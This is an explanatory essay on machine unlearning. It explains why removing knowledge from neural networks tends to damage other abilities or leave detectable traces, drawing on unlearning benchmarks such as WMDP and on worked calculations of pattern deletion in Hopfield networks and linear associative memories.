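# Why removing a capability from a neural network can damage others or leave traces

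## What unlearning is meant to achieve and how it can fail

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove specific knowledge or skills from a trained neural network while leaving its other abilities intact. Interest in it began with privacy. European data-protection law lets people demand the deletion of their personal data, and researchers wanted to know what a company should do about a model already trained on it. Interest has since spread to copyright and safety. A language model (a network that learns to predict text) learns hazardous information from its training data, and a developer who could remove that information would not have to rely on the model refusing to share it.

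A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. A modern language model has billions of them. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step, the network predicts each next word in some text, and a number called the loss measures how bad the predictions were. The training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). Training repeats this an enormous number of times, and each step changes nearly all the weights, including those that earlier steps changed. As a result, no part of the finished network corresponds to a page of training text the way a database row corresponds to a customer. Bogen, Cooper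 and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find a training example in the weights and delete it. A developer can train a new model without the example, but doing so is very expensive.

### The forget set and the retain set

Suppose a developer wants a model that is good at biology and medicine but has no knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. The forget set is the examples or topic whose influence the developer wants to remove, which here might be a collection of research papers on dangerous pathogens. The retain set is the examples the developer trains on during unlearning to protect what the model should keep. These might be textbook biology or just general encyclopedia text.

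Privacy researchers divide all the training data between the two sets. Safety researchers use the terms more loosely, for curated samples of unwanted and wanted ability that need not come from the training data, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. This looseness is hard to avoid, because a fact or capability may derive from records that nobody has identified, but it makes the results depend on which documents someone chooses. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied the step before unlearning, in which someone turns a request into a set of documents. One way of choosing the documents suppressed the requested text almost completely but also damaged content that nobody had asked to remove.

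### Two goals under one name

People who speak of unlearning want one of two things, and they often run them together.

Some researchers want to remove the influence of particular training data. If D is the training data and F is the forget set, the standard of success is the retrained model, which the same training procedure produces from scratch on D without F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this goal. Because training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), retraining yields a distribution of possible models. They define unlearning as exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as Train(D∖F), and as approximate if the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ. The distance may compare weights or behaviour, which are very different demands.

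Others want incapability, which means the model should be unable to do a task, whatever data it learned the task from, and unable to work out how from the knowledge it is allowed to keep. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim for safety as roughly that the updated system should neither show nor retain the forgotten knowledge or behaviour, and that its performance on unrelated tasks should not change.

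A model that never saw the dangerous papers may still be capable of what they describe. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. They also give an example from image generation. CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures, saw no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, but it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's own photographs of him. The model fully meets the goal of influence removal, since the unlicensed images never influenced it, but it doesn't meet the goal of incapability.

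Removing the influence of training data can also require removing a skill the developer wants to keep. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that trained, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems and became better at mathematics in general. If a model retrained without those solutions would lack that improvement, a method that faithfully removes their influence must remove the improvement too. A method that preserves the skill may be useful, but it has not removed the influence of the data.

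Influence removal therefore has a definite reference model, even if few can afford to build it, but there is no generally accepted reference for incapability. The obvious candidate is a model trained on data with all the hazardous material filtered out, which Lee and colleagues use and call an oracle. In their main experiments the unwanted capability is Korean, or multiplication and division, so it is easy to say what belongs to it. For bioweapons, what to filter out is the very point in dispute. A light filter leaves a model that can infer much of the removed material, while a heavy one also removes virology and some of medicine. Each filter defines a different reference model, and choosing among them is a policy decision that no fact about the network can settle.

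Unlearning can fail because part of the capability lies outside the model. Bogen and colleagues note that a user may already have most of a recipe and need only one innocuous piece, or may put the removed information into the prompt and let the model reason from there. Barez and colleagues argue that it is much harder to specify what to remove for a capability than for a fact, which can be fairly local, because a capability combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields and each harmless on its own. They regard privacy, where the records are identifiable, as the most viable use of unlearning. For dual-use knowledge, they note that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may also be unable to recognise and avoid them.

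### Two families of method

Most unlearning methods train the existing model further, using a loss with two parts. One part reduces the model's performance on the forget set, while the other preserves its performance on the retain set.

Gradient ascent reverses training by moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. On its own it also disrupts unrelated knowledge, as Barez and colleagues report, so researchers usually combine it with ordinary descent on the retain set. The combination, called gradient difference, minimises −L(forget) + L(retain). The loss on a piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives it, so the loss has no upper limit. The forget term therefore keeps pushing the network to make the text less likely, even after it knows no more about the text than a model that never read it. Negative preference optimisation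 (NPO), a popular variant, bounds the ascent by comparing the network with its original version.

The other family works on internal representations. When a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains the network so that its activations at one chosen layer move towards a random direction whenever it processes forget-set text. Let h(x) be the new activations on a text x, h₀(x) the original ones, u the random direction and c a scaling factor. RMU minimises the average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set plus α times the average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set. On forget-set text, the later layers then receive noise instead of usable information about the text, so the network answers incorrectly.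 The loss does not require the information in earlier layers to disappear. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of the effect comes from noise the network injects once it detects a harmful context, which would mean that it still recognises the subject.

### The usual test of hazardous knowledge

The paper that introduced RMU also introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test used in most unlearning research aimed at safety. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by experts: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

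Li and colleagues could not publish questions on how to make weapons, so they sorted knowledge into levels of hazard, with general biology at the bottom, expert-level virology in the middle and bioweapons at the top, and wrote questions for the middle level only. These questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most hazardous knowledge, in the hope that removing the middle level from a model will also keep it from reaching the top level. They had some evidence that this proxy works, because the models they tested scored about the same on the public biology questions as on 122 others withheld as too sensitive to publish, both before and after unlearning. To measure what survives unlearning, researchers usually add MMLU, a broad set of exam questions on academic subjects. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still judges its results by accuracy on both sets of questions.

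Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, while a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together. The inference from a low score is sound for an ordinary model, which can be expected to answer correctly when it has the knowledge. It is much weaker for a model just trained to do badly on this subject. Yoon and colleagues accordingly describe WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. WMDP does not compare the model with a retrained one, and a score near 25% could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the training interferes with its use.

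### Damage and traces

Unlearning can go wrong by taking too much or too little.

Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or skill that was meant to stay. After Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology, their model kept its college biology but lost a good deal of introductory virology. Whether a loss counts as damage depends on the goal. If the goal is to match the retrained model, a loss that the retrained model shares is not damage. If the goal is to make the model incapable of something, someone has to decide what it should keep, and any loss of that is damage.

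A residual trace is information about the forgotten material that remains in the weights, whether or not it shows in the model's behaviour. Suppression is the clearest way to leave one, because it stops the model from outputting knowledge that is still in the weights. Removal also erases the information from the weights. Suppression can be enough when the developer controls all access to the model and worries only about casual users, but it is a poor safeguard for a model whose weights anyone can download and train further.

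A model that has lost a fact and one that only fails to state it can look identical from outside. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, showed this with small language models whose contents were known in advance. Kaleem taught them the birthplaces of 108 invented people, then tried to make them forget 48 of these. One comparison model never learned the 48. In another, Kaleem ran unlearning on the upper layers only and froze the lower ones, which ensured that the facts were still there. Asked for the birthplaces, these two models did equally badly. Kaleem measured how well different tests distinguished them using AUROC, a statistic that is 0.5 when a test cannot tell two models apart and 1 when it separates them perfectly. Tests based on the models' answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Tests of their internals, or of how readily they learned the facts in further training, scored between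 0.65 and 1.00.

So internal tests can detect suppression, but Kaleem's results on real unlearning methods suggest that they can't certify removal. In models unlearned with NPO, and in one unlearned with RMU, a linear probe (a simple classifier that tries to read a fact off the activations) found no more trace of the birthplaces than in the model that had never learned them. Yet the unlearned models relearned the birthplaces faster than that model could learn them. The probe missed the remaining information because it was no longer in a form that a probe can read.

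Unlearning also made the correct answers far less likely than they were in a model that had never been taught them. In GPT-2 Small, the smaller of the two networks in the study, the never-taught model typically gave the correct city a probability of about one in 8,000. After NPO, that probability was below one in a hundred trillion. Some of this drop was general damage, since the correct answers for people no model had learned about also became far less likely. The rest was specific to the forgotten people and is itself a trace, because a model never taught about them would not make their actual birthplaces so unlikely.

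### Forced, or merely not yet solved?

Retraining from scratch without the forget set leaves no trace of it and, measured against the retrained model, does no damage. A clean result is therefore possible, but it is still unknown whether a method can reach or approach it by starting from weights already trained on the forget set and using much less compute than retraining. Damage and traces may be unavoidable because of how networks store knowledge, or they may come from flaws in current methods that better ones will avoid.

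A member of Lee's team makes the pessimistic case in a personal post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, which argues that networks are not organised by capability. Training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and those weights support many behaviours at once. Removing one capability therefore means rebuilding a structure on which others depend, and the work required is proportional to how much has to change. On this view, an efficient and thorough unlearning algorithm may be an incoherent goal, at least until networks become much sparser and easier to interpret. The team's own experiment gives this view some support, because a network trained until its outputs matched those of a never-exposed model still relearned the forgotten skill faster than that model did. But the post is offered as intuition, and it acknowledges having no formal argument for one of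 its central assumptions, that retraining will simply reconnect the old structure.

Li and colleagues optimistically attributed the loss of virology knowledge to imprecision, noting that their retain set was general encyclopedia text, which didn't specify which biology to preserve. They had also collected a retain set of ordinary biology, the natural remedy, but found that unlearning worked better without it, because text so close to the forbidden subject tended to reteach it. This might be a defect of one method, or it might be an effect of entanglement, the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations or weights.

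An argument about how networks store memories could settle the matter, whereas more failed methods would not, since they are compatible with both views. The argument would have to show that removing one memory from a set of weights that holds many must disturb the others or leave something behind. It would also have to show how this effect depends on how full the network is and how similar the memories are. Making such an argument requires a network simple enough that we can write down exactly what each memory contributes to each weight.

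## How one set of weights stores many memories, and how many fit

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a simple network of N units, each always in one of two states. Hopfield wrote these states as 1 and 0, but most later work uses +1 and −1. A memory is a pattern, meaning one setting of all N units. If each unit is a pixel, a pattern is a black-and-white picture. Every unit connects to every other, and the weight Jᵢⱼ between units i and j is the same in both directions.

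### Storing and recalling a pattern

The network learns by the Hebb rule, which takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb. If ξᵢ^μ is the state of unit i in pattern μ, the rule for storing P patterns is

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ

where the sum runs over all P patterns and each Jᵢᵢ is zero. A pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two units if it puts them in the same state, and subtracts 1/N if it puts them in opposite states. So every pattern changes every weight, and each weight is a running total over all the patterns. Suppose a network has stored 50 patterns and one of its weights is 2/N. Then 26 patterns put those two units in the same state and 24 put them in opposite states, but the weight does not show which patterns did which.

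To recall a pattern, we start the network in a state that resembles it, such as a damaged copy, and update the units one at a time. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get its field, hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Sⱼ, where Sⱼ is the current state of unit j, and takes the field's sign as its new state. For example, suppose a network of four units has stored only the pattern (+1, −1, −1, +1) and starts with the first unit wrong, at (−1, −1, −1, +1). The weights between the first unit and the others are −¼, −¼ and +¼, so its field is ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = ¾. The field is positive, so the unit flips to +1 and the network recovers the pattern.

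Hopfield showed that this process always stops. He defined an energy for each state of the network, E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ. Because the weights are symmetric, a unit that flips to match its field changes the energy by −2|hᵢ|, so the energy falls with every flip. The network has only finitely many states, so it must eventually reach one in which no unit flips. Recall therefore takes the network to a local minimum of the energy. The Hebb rule is a way of putting a minimum at each stored pattern, though minima also form elsewhere, at spurious states.

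### Crosstalk

Patterns that share weights interfere with each other. Suppose the network is exactly in pattern ν, and ask whether unit i will stay as it is. It will if its field has the same sign as its correct state ξᵢ^ν, that is, if the product of the two is positive. Putting the Hebb rule into the field gives

ξᵢ^ν hᵢ ≈ 1 + (1/N) Σ_{μ≠ν} Σ_{j≠i} ξᵢ^ν ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ ξⱼ^ν

The 1 comes from pattern ν itself. Everything after it is crosstalk, the noise that the other patterns add. If the patterns are random, each product in the sum is +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are about NP of them, so their sum is typically about √(NP) in size, and dividing by N leaves √(P/N). The crosstalk therefore follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance α = P/N, a ratio called the load.

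The unit flips wrongly if the crosstalk is below −1. The probability of this is ½ erfc(1/√(2α)), where erfc is a standard function for the tails of a normal distribution. One example is a network of 1,000 units that stores random patterns.

With 50 patterns, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.22, so it must reach about 4.5 standard deviations to flip a unit. The chance of that is about one in 260,000 for each bit. The patterns contain only 50,000 bits in total, so most likely all the patterns are perfectly stable. With 138 patterns, the standard deviation is 0.37, and crosstalk of 2.7 standard deviations is enough to flip a unit. The chance rises to 0.36%, or three to four wrong bits in each 1,000-bit pattern.

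Real memories are not random, and the similarity between them affects how much they interfere. As the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) points out, patterns that agree on exactly half their units produce no crosstalk. Similar patterns interfere more than random ones. If two patterns have overlap q (the average of ξᵢ^μ ξᵢ^ν over all units), each adds q to the other's field where they agree and subtracts q where they differ, so they disturb each other on exactly the units that distinguish them.

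### Why recall collapses at a load of 0.138

This network can store only about 138 patterns, even though just three or four bits in 1,000 are wrong at that load and the network corrects errors. Hopfield had already seen recall fail in simulations with 100 units. When the network stored five memories, they were almost always stable. When it stored 15, about half settled with fewer than five errors, while the rest ended up in states very different from where they started.

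In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated that each pattern stored in a very large network has a stable state close to it until the load reaches about 0.138 patterns per neuron. These recall states no longer exist above that load.

The first-step error rate misses this because errors cause more errors. Each wrong bit weakens the signal a little: if the network's overlap with the pattern has dropped to m, the signal is m instead of 1. But wrong bits also strengthen the noise, and this does most of the damage. A unit flips because other patterns pushed it, so once it has flipped, the network is slightly closer to those patterns, and they push harder on the remaining units. Amit and colleagues express this with a factor r that multiplies the variance of the crosstalk. A settled recall state must satisfy

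m = erf(m/√(2αr)), r = 1/(1 − C)², C = √(2/(παr)) · exp(−m²/(2αr))

where erf is 1 − erfc and C measures how readily the units flip in response to a small push. At a load of 0.05, r is almost exactly 1 and the first-step estimate is good. At 0.138, r is about 1.5. The variance of the noise has grown from 0.138 to about 0.20, m is 0.967, and around 1.5% of the bits are wrong, some four times as many as after the first step. At any higher load the equations have no solution with m above zero. *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons* (2026) arrives at the same figure and describes it as the point where the stable recall state merges with an unstable one. If r stayed at 1, the first equation alone would allow recall to fade gradually, up to a load of about 0.64. The abrupt collapse comes from the amplified noise.

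The figure of 0.138 comes from a non-rigorous method in statistical physics, and Amit and colleagues thought the true value might be slightly higher. Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi, in *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model*, proved that a stable state exists up to 0.113. Capacity also depends on how many errors one accepts. For error-free recall, Amit and colleagues' limit is α = 1/(2 ln N), which allows only about 72 patterns for 1,000 units.

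Hopfield noted that storing patterns beyond a network's capacity makes all its memories irretrievable, not just the latest one, because the same noise affects them all. He suggested limiting each weight to whole numbers from −3 to 3. The network then keeps its recent memories but loses the oldest.

### Other learning rules store more

The Hebb rule gives each pattern the same fixed contribution, whatever else the network has stored. Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many patterns would fit if we could choose the weights freely, and *The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989) rederives her result by another method. Her calculation looks at one unit at a time. Pattern μ is stable at unit i if ξᵢ^μ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ ξⱼ^μ is positive. Each pattern places one such condition on the unit's N incoming weights and rules out half of all settings. As the number of patterns P grows, the region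 of settings that meets every condition shrinks, and for random patterns it vanishes at P = 2N.

This limit is more than fourteen times the capacity of the Hebb rule, and simple algorithms that correct the weights whenever a pattern fails can approach it. In *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reached a load of 1.59 with 100 units. They trained each unit so that its input from the other units and the correct answer carried the same information about its output.

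The extra capacity makes damaged patterns harder to repair. Mézard notes that a network can repair more damage to a pattern when the pattern meets its conditions by a wide margin, and at P = 2N there is no margin left. Blümel and colleagues measured their capacity by starting the network in the undamaged pattern, which does not test repair. Gardner's weights also need not be symmetric, so the energy argument no longer guarantees that the network comes to rest.

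For unlearning, losing track of what each pattern contributed to the weights matters more. Under the Hebb rule, each weight is a sum with one known term per pattern. When an algorithm instead adjusts the weights until all the patterns fit, the weights have no such terms, because the adjustment for one pattern depends on which others were there. The weights of language models also lack these terms.

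### From patterns to facts

To complete "The capital of France is", a language model has to pick one answer from a fixed vocabulary rather than restore a damaged pattern. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) study the simplest memory that does this in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. They note that other researchers have found that layers of trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, work in a similar way.

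A linear associative memory is a single d × d matrix W. Each fact μ pairs a cue eμ with an answer uμ, both lists of d numbers. The score of answer ρ for cue μ is uρᵀWeμ, and recall succeeds if the right answer scores higher than all the others. The Hebb rule becomes W = Σ_μ uμeμᵀ, again with one term per fact.

So does crosstalk. Suppose there are p facts with random cues and answers, scaled so that a right answer scores about 1. Each wrong answer then has a random score with a standard deviation of about √p/d. The right answer must beat the largest of these scores, and the largest of p normally distributed numbers is about √(2 ln p) standard deviations above the mean. Setting √p/d × √(2 ln p) equal to 1 gives

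p ln p / d² = ½

This rough argument gives the right answer. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the threshold for a simplified version of the problem, and Barnfield and colleagues proved it for the original. In large memories, a matrix that can recall every fact exists below the threshold but not above it.

The Hebb rule reaches only ⅛. Its scores for right answers are noisy too, so a few right answers score unusually low and lose to wrong ones. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best matrix avoids this by raising each right answer's score just enough to win, with little variation between facts.

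For d = 4,096, a common width for language models with several billion parameters, the matrix has 16.8 million weights. The formula gives a capacity of roughly 630,000 facts with the best weights and 174,000 with the Hebb rule. These figures are illustrations and assume that the facts are unrelated. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large d, and networks stored more than it predicts at the sizes Giorlandino and colleagues tested. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the 630,000 to about 860,000.

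Overload also does less damage here than in a Hopfield network. Barnfield and colleagues show that when there are too many facts to rank every right answer first, the right answers can still rank near the top. So a fact can disappear from a model's answers but remain easy to detect in its scores, which is one form a residual trace could take.

### Dense associative memories

Some associative memories can exceed these limits, at least by one way of counting. Apart from a constant, the energy of a Hopfield network with N units is −(N/2) Σ_μ mμ², where mμ is the network's overlap with pattern μ. With 100 units, the pattern we want to recall has an overlap of 1 and a random pattern has one of about 0.1. Their squares are 1 and about 0.01, so a hundred random patterns together contribute about as much to the energy as the right one. A dense associative memory replaces the square with a steeper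 function. With the tenth power, a typical random pattern contributes only about one ten-billionth as much as the right one. Giorlandino and colleagues recount that sufficiently steep functions, such as the exponential, let the number of stored patterns grow exponentially with the number of units.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes a version in which the network compares its current state with each stored pattern separately and returns a weighted mixture of the patterns, dominated by the closest. The network must therefore store every pattern in full, and each new one adds N more numbers, so exponential capacity does not mean that a fixed set of weights can hold exponentially many memories. The memories interfere less because they no longer share weights.

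### How full is a language model?

To compare these capacities with those of language models, we can count bits per weight. Picking one answer out of p takes log₂ p bits, and a random pattern of N units holds N bits. The first row of the table does not include the small loss from imperfect recall.

| Memory | What fits | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network, Hebb rule | 0.138N patterns in N²/2 separate weights | 0.28 |
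| Same units, best weights (Gardner) | 2N patterns in N² weights | 2 |
| Linear associative memory, Hebb rule | p ln p = d²/8 | 0.18 |
| Linear associative memory, best weights | p ln p = d²/2 | 0.72 |

No such theory exists for transformers, so researchers measure their capacity by experiment. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (mostly weights), on random sequences. Random data has no regularities to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it, and the improvement over chance gives the amount memorised in bits. The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger ones, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits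 per parameter.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits per parameter, from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds 0.78 bits for its own family of transformers on a task with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model, and reports 2.00 bits per parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It treats that figure as a lower bound because training was short and the count excluded sequences the adapter had only partly learned. The studies used different tasks and training lengths, so some spread is expected, but a few bits per parameter at most seems a fair summary.

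Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold only about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. If the training text were random, the model could store only a tiny fraction of it.

But text has regularities, and a network that can use them responds differently to overload. Models that Morris and colleagues trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples.

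This makes it hard to say what a language model's load is. Counting documents doesn't measure it, because part of what the model stores is what the documents have in common. Estimates of bits per parameter give a ceiling, but nobody seems to have measured how close a deployed model is to it, so we can't say whether its load is equivalent to 0.05 or 0.138 on the Hopfield scale. The sharing itself is still a problem for unlearning, because a skill distilled from thousands of documents, unlike a random pattern, is not a separate item that happens to overlap with others.

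### What carries over to a transformer

The review *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* attributes the recent revival of interest in Hopfield models to their close relationship with transformers. That relationship has two parts that are easy to confuse.

Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words in a text. It compares a query with a set of keys and returns a mixture of their associated values, weighted towards the best match. Pham shows that a dense associative memory updates itself in the same way. But the keys and values in attention come from the text the model is currently reading, so the huge capacity of dense memories is relevant to how well a model can look things up in its prompt, and is little evidence of how much it can keep in its weights.

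The other concerns the weights, which unlearning has to change. The linear associative memory is the closer analogy here. Many facts share the same weights, each fact adds noise to the recall of the others, and the noise grows as more facts are stored.

A Hopfield network updates its units until they settle, and its collapse at 0.138 memories per unit depends on errors feeding back through the same weights. A transformer passes its input through a fixed series of layers for each word it predicts, has no energy that must fall, and stores information across many matrices with nonlinear steps between them. We therefore have no reason to expect a transformer to collapse as suddenly, or at 0.138. Its memories are also far from random, and it learns them by gradient descent, so nobody can write its weights as a sum with one term per memory. The weights of a Hopfield network trained with the Hebb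 rule are such a sum, so the obvious way to delete a memory is to subtract its term.

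## Deleting one memory from a Hopfield network

Pattern 1 contributes the term ξᵢ¹ξⱼ¹/N to the weight between units i and j, so deleting it means setting

Jᵢⱼ ← Jᵢⱼ − (1/N) ξᵢ¹ ξⱼ¹

for every pair of units. What remains is the sum over the other patterns, which is also what the Hebb rule produces in a network that never stored pattern 1. In the earlier example of a weight of 2/N, deleting one of the 26 patterns that put its two units in the same state leaves 1/N, just as if the network had stored only the other 49. (Hopfield's own procedure called unlearning is something else, and targets spurious states.)

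The new network has exactly the weights that retraining without pattern 1 would produce, so no test of it can find a trace of that pattern. Computing these weights takes one subtraction each. Someone who kept the old weights could recover the pattern by subtracting the new ones, but only because the old weights still contain it.

Deleting one pattern makes the others slightly more stable on average. With 1,000 units and 50 random patterns, the chance that crosstalk flips a given bit falls from about one in 260,000 to one in 320,000. An individual bit can become more or less stable, because crosstalk can either reinforce or oppose its stored value. Sarup and Seok call these effects constructive and destructive crosstalk in *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017). They calculate how storing one more pattern changes the crosstalk on every unit of every earlier pattern, and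 deletion reverses those changes. For random patterns in the 1,000-unit example, the typical change is about 0.03, compared with a signal of 1.

Shared storage alone does not make damage or traces inevitable. All 50 patterns used all 499,500 weights, yet deleting one left no trace and did not damage the others. This worked because each pattern's contribution was a separate term in a sum, and whoever deleted the pattern knew its term exactly.

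### Leaving part of the pattern behind

Subtracting only four-fifths of pattern 1's term leaves that pattern with a strength of 0.2, while the others stay at 1. Unless stated otherwise, the figures from here on are illustrations for the same network of 1,000 units and 50 random patterns.

When the network starts in pattern 1, a bit keeps its value only if the product ξᵢ¹hᵢ is positive. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) calls this product the bit's signed stability margin. The margin now averages 0.2 instead of 1, but the crosstalk still has a standard deviation of 0.22, so about 19% of the bits flip at the first step. These errors cause more errors, and recall fails.

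Karandashev, Kryzhanovsky and Litinskii (2012), in *Weighted Patterns as a Tool for Improving the Hopfield Model*, calculated how strong a pattern must be for the network to recall it when its strength differs from that of all the rest. At a load of 0.05, their equations give a minimum of about 0.65. In their simulations at loads of 0.12 and 0.38, with up to 30,000 units, recall jumped close to the predicted strengths of 0.944 and 1.501, respectively, and larger networks followed the predicted step more closely.

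A pattern that the network cannot recall may still be easy to detect. Take the average of the margins over all the units:

T = (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢhᵢ = ξᵀJξ/N

Each margin is mostly noise, but averaging over 1,000 units removes most of it. The noise left in T has a standard deviation of √(2α/N), which is 0.01 here. (Independent noise would average down to 0.007, but the symmetric weights count each pair of units twice.) A pattern the network never stored scores about 0, while the partly deleted pattern scores about 0.2, which is 20 standard deviations higher.

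In *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007), Cortes, Greve and colleagues used essentially this test to model familiarity, the sense of having met someone before without remembering where. They measured the network's energy, which differs from T only in scale, sign and a constant. By their calculation, the signal stays larger than the noise until the network has stored N²/2 patterns. For 1,000 units that is 500,000 patterns, compared with about 138 that the network can recall. They attribute the gap to the information each task needs, which is one bit to recognise a pattern and all of the pattern's bits to recall it.

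Recall therefore fails long before detection does, whatever the load. The table shows the weakest pattern a network can still recall at each load, and how far that pattern stands out in T in a network of 1,000 units. Karandashev and colleagues report the strength for a load of 0.12, and the other two strengths come from solving their equations.

| Load | Strength needed for recall | Noise in T | Standard deviations above zero at that strength |
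|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.0045 | 73 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.010 | 65 |
| 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.015 | 61 |

In the network with the highest load, removing 7% of a pattern is enough to stop recall. The unlearning would then appear successful to someone who tested only recall. The pattern remains detectable with T until much more of it is removed. At a load of 0.05, T comes within three standard deviations of zero only after 97% of the pattern is removed.

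The test needs a candidate pattern, but the candidate can be quite inaccurate. A candidate with a quarter of its bits wrong has an overlap of 0.5 with the true pattern and scores 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05, which is still five standard deviations.

Someone who has the weights may not need a candidate, because the pattern left at strength 0.2 stands out from the others, which all have strength 1. A standard calculation finds the weight matrix's eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the factor for each. The 49 intact patterns produce factors between roughly 0.55 and 1.45, and the directions that no pattern uses all have factors of about −0.05. One other eigenvector has a factor near 0.14, and the signs of its entries match the deleted pattern almost bit for bit, possibly with every sign reversed. The incomplete deletion has therefore made this pattern easier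 to extract than the intact ones, which the same calculation would not separate as neatly because their equal strengths mix them together.

The remaining strength of 0.2 also makes the pattern quicker to restore. Recall requires a strength of 0.65, so the partly deleted pattern needs another 0.45, while a network that never stored it needs the full 0.65. If each new presentation adds 0.1, the partly deleted pattern can be recalled after five presentations instead of seven.

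### Taking away too much

Subtracting 1.2 times the term gives pattern 1 a strength of −0.2, so its contribution to the energy changes from a valley to a hill. A network that starts in the pattern then flips about 81% of its bits at the first step, compared with about half if it had never stored the pattern.

T is now about −0.2, which is 20 standard deviations below zero. Anyone who ignores the sign of T will therefore find this negative trace as easily as a positive one of the same size. Kaleem's unlearned models showed the same kind of trace when they gave implausibly low probabilities to people's true birthplaces.

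A test of relearning speed alone would miss the overshoot and make the network look cleaner than one that never stored the pattern. Restoring recall requires raising the pattern's strength from −0.2 to 0.65, which takes nine presentations that each add 0.1. The network that never stored the pattern needs only seven.

Overshooting does little harm to the recall of unrelated patterns. A pattern of strength s adds s²/N to the variance of their crosstalk, so their recall is best when s is zero, and a strength of −1 harms it as much as a strength of +1. With one pattern among 50, the harm is small in both cases. Karandashev and colleagues found that in a very large network, recall of the other patterns does not depend on s between 0 and 1.

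### Damage to similar patterns

Deleting a pattern can do more damage to patterns that are similar to it. Suppose the network should keep pattern 2, whose overlap with pattern 1 is c. Crosstalk from pattern 1 supports pattern 2 on the units where the two agree, so subtracting an amount η of pattern 1 lowers pattern 2's margin by ηc on those units and raises it by ηc on the others.

In this example, c = 0.6, so the two patterns agree on 800 units and differ on 200. The last column of the table gives the expected number of wrong bits one step after the network starts in pattern 2.

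| Strength of pattern 1 | Average margin, 800 shared units | Average margin, 200 differing units | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before deletion) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 7 |
| 0 (exact deletion) | 1.0 | 1.0 | under 0.01 |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 29 |

Exact deletion removes the support that pattern 1 gave pattern 2 on their shared units, so pattern 2's margin there falls from 1.6 to 1.0. In a fuller network, at a load of 0.12, one or two of the 800 shared bits go wrong after the deletion, when almost none did before. But a network that never stored pattern 1 would also lack this support, so the loss is not damage if the retrained model is the standard. Pattern 2 benefits overall from the deletion, because pattern 1 was disturbing the bits where the two patterns differ.

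Once the strength falls below zero, each further unit subtracted lowers the margin of the shared units by another 0.6. This is real damage, because the retrained model has no such loss. The damage also adds up over a forget set. If someone deletes ten patterns that each have an overlap of 0.6 with pattern 2, and overshoots each by 0.1, pattern 2's margin falls by 0.6 on the units where it agrees with all ten. A single pattern would have to overshoot to −1 to cause the same loss on those units.

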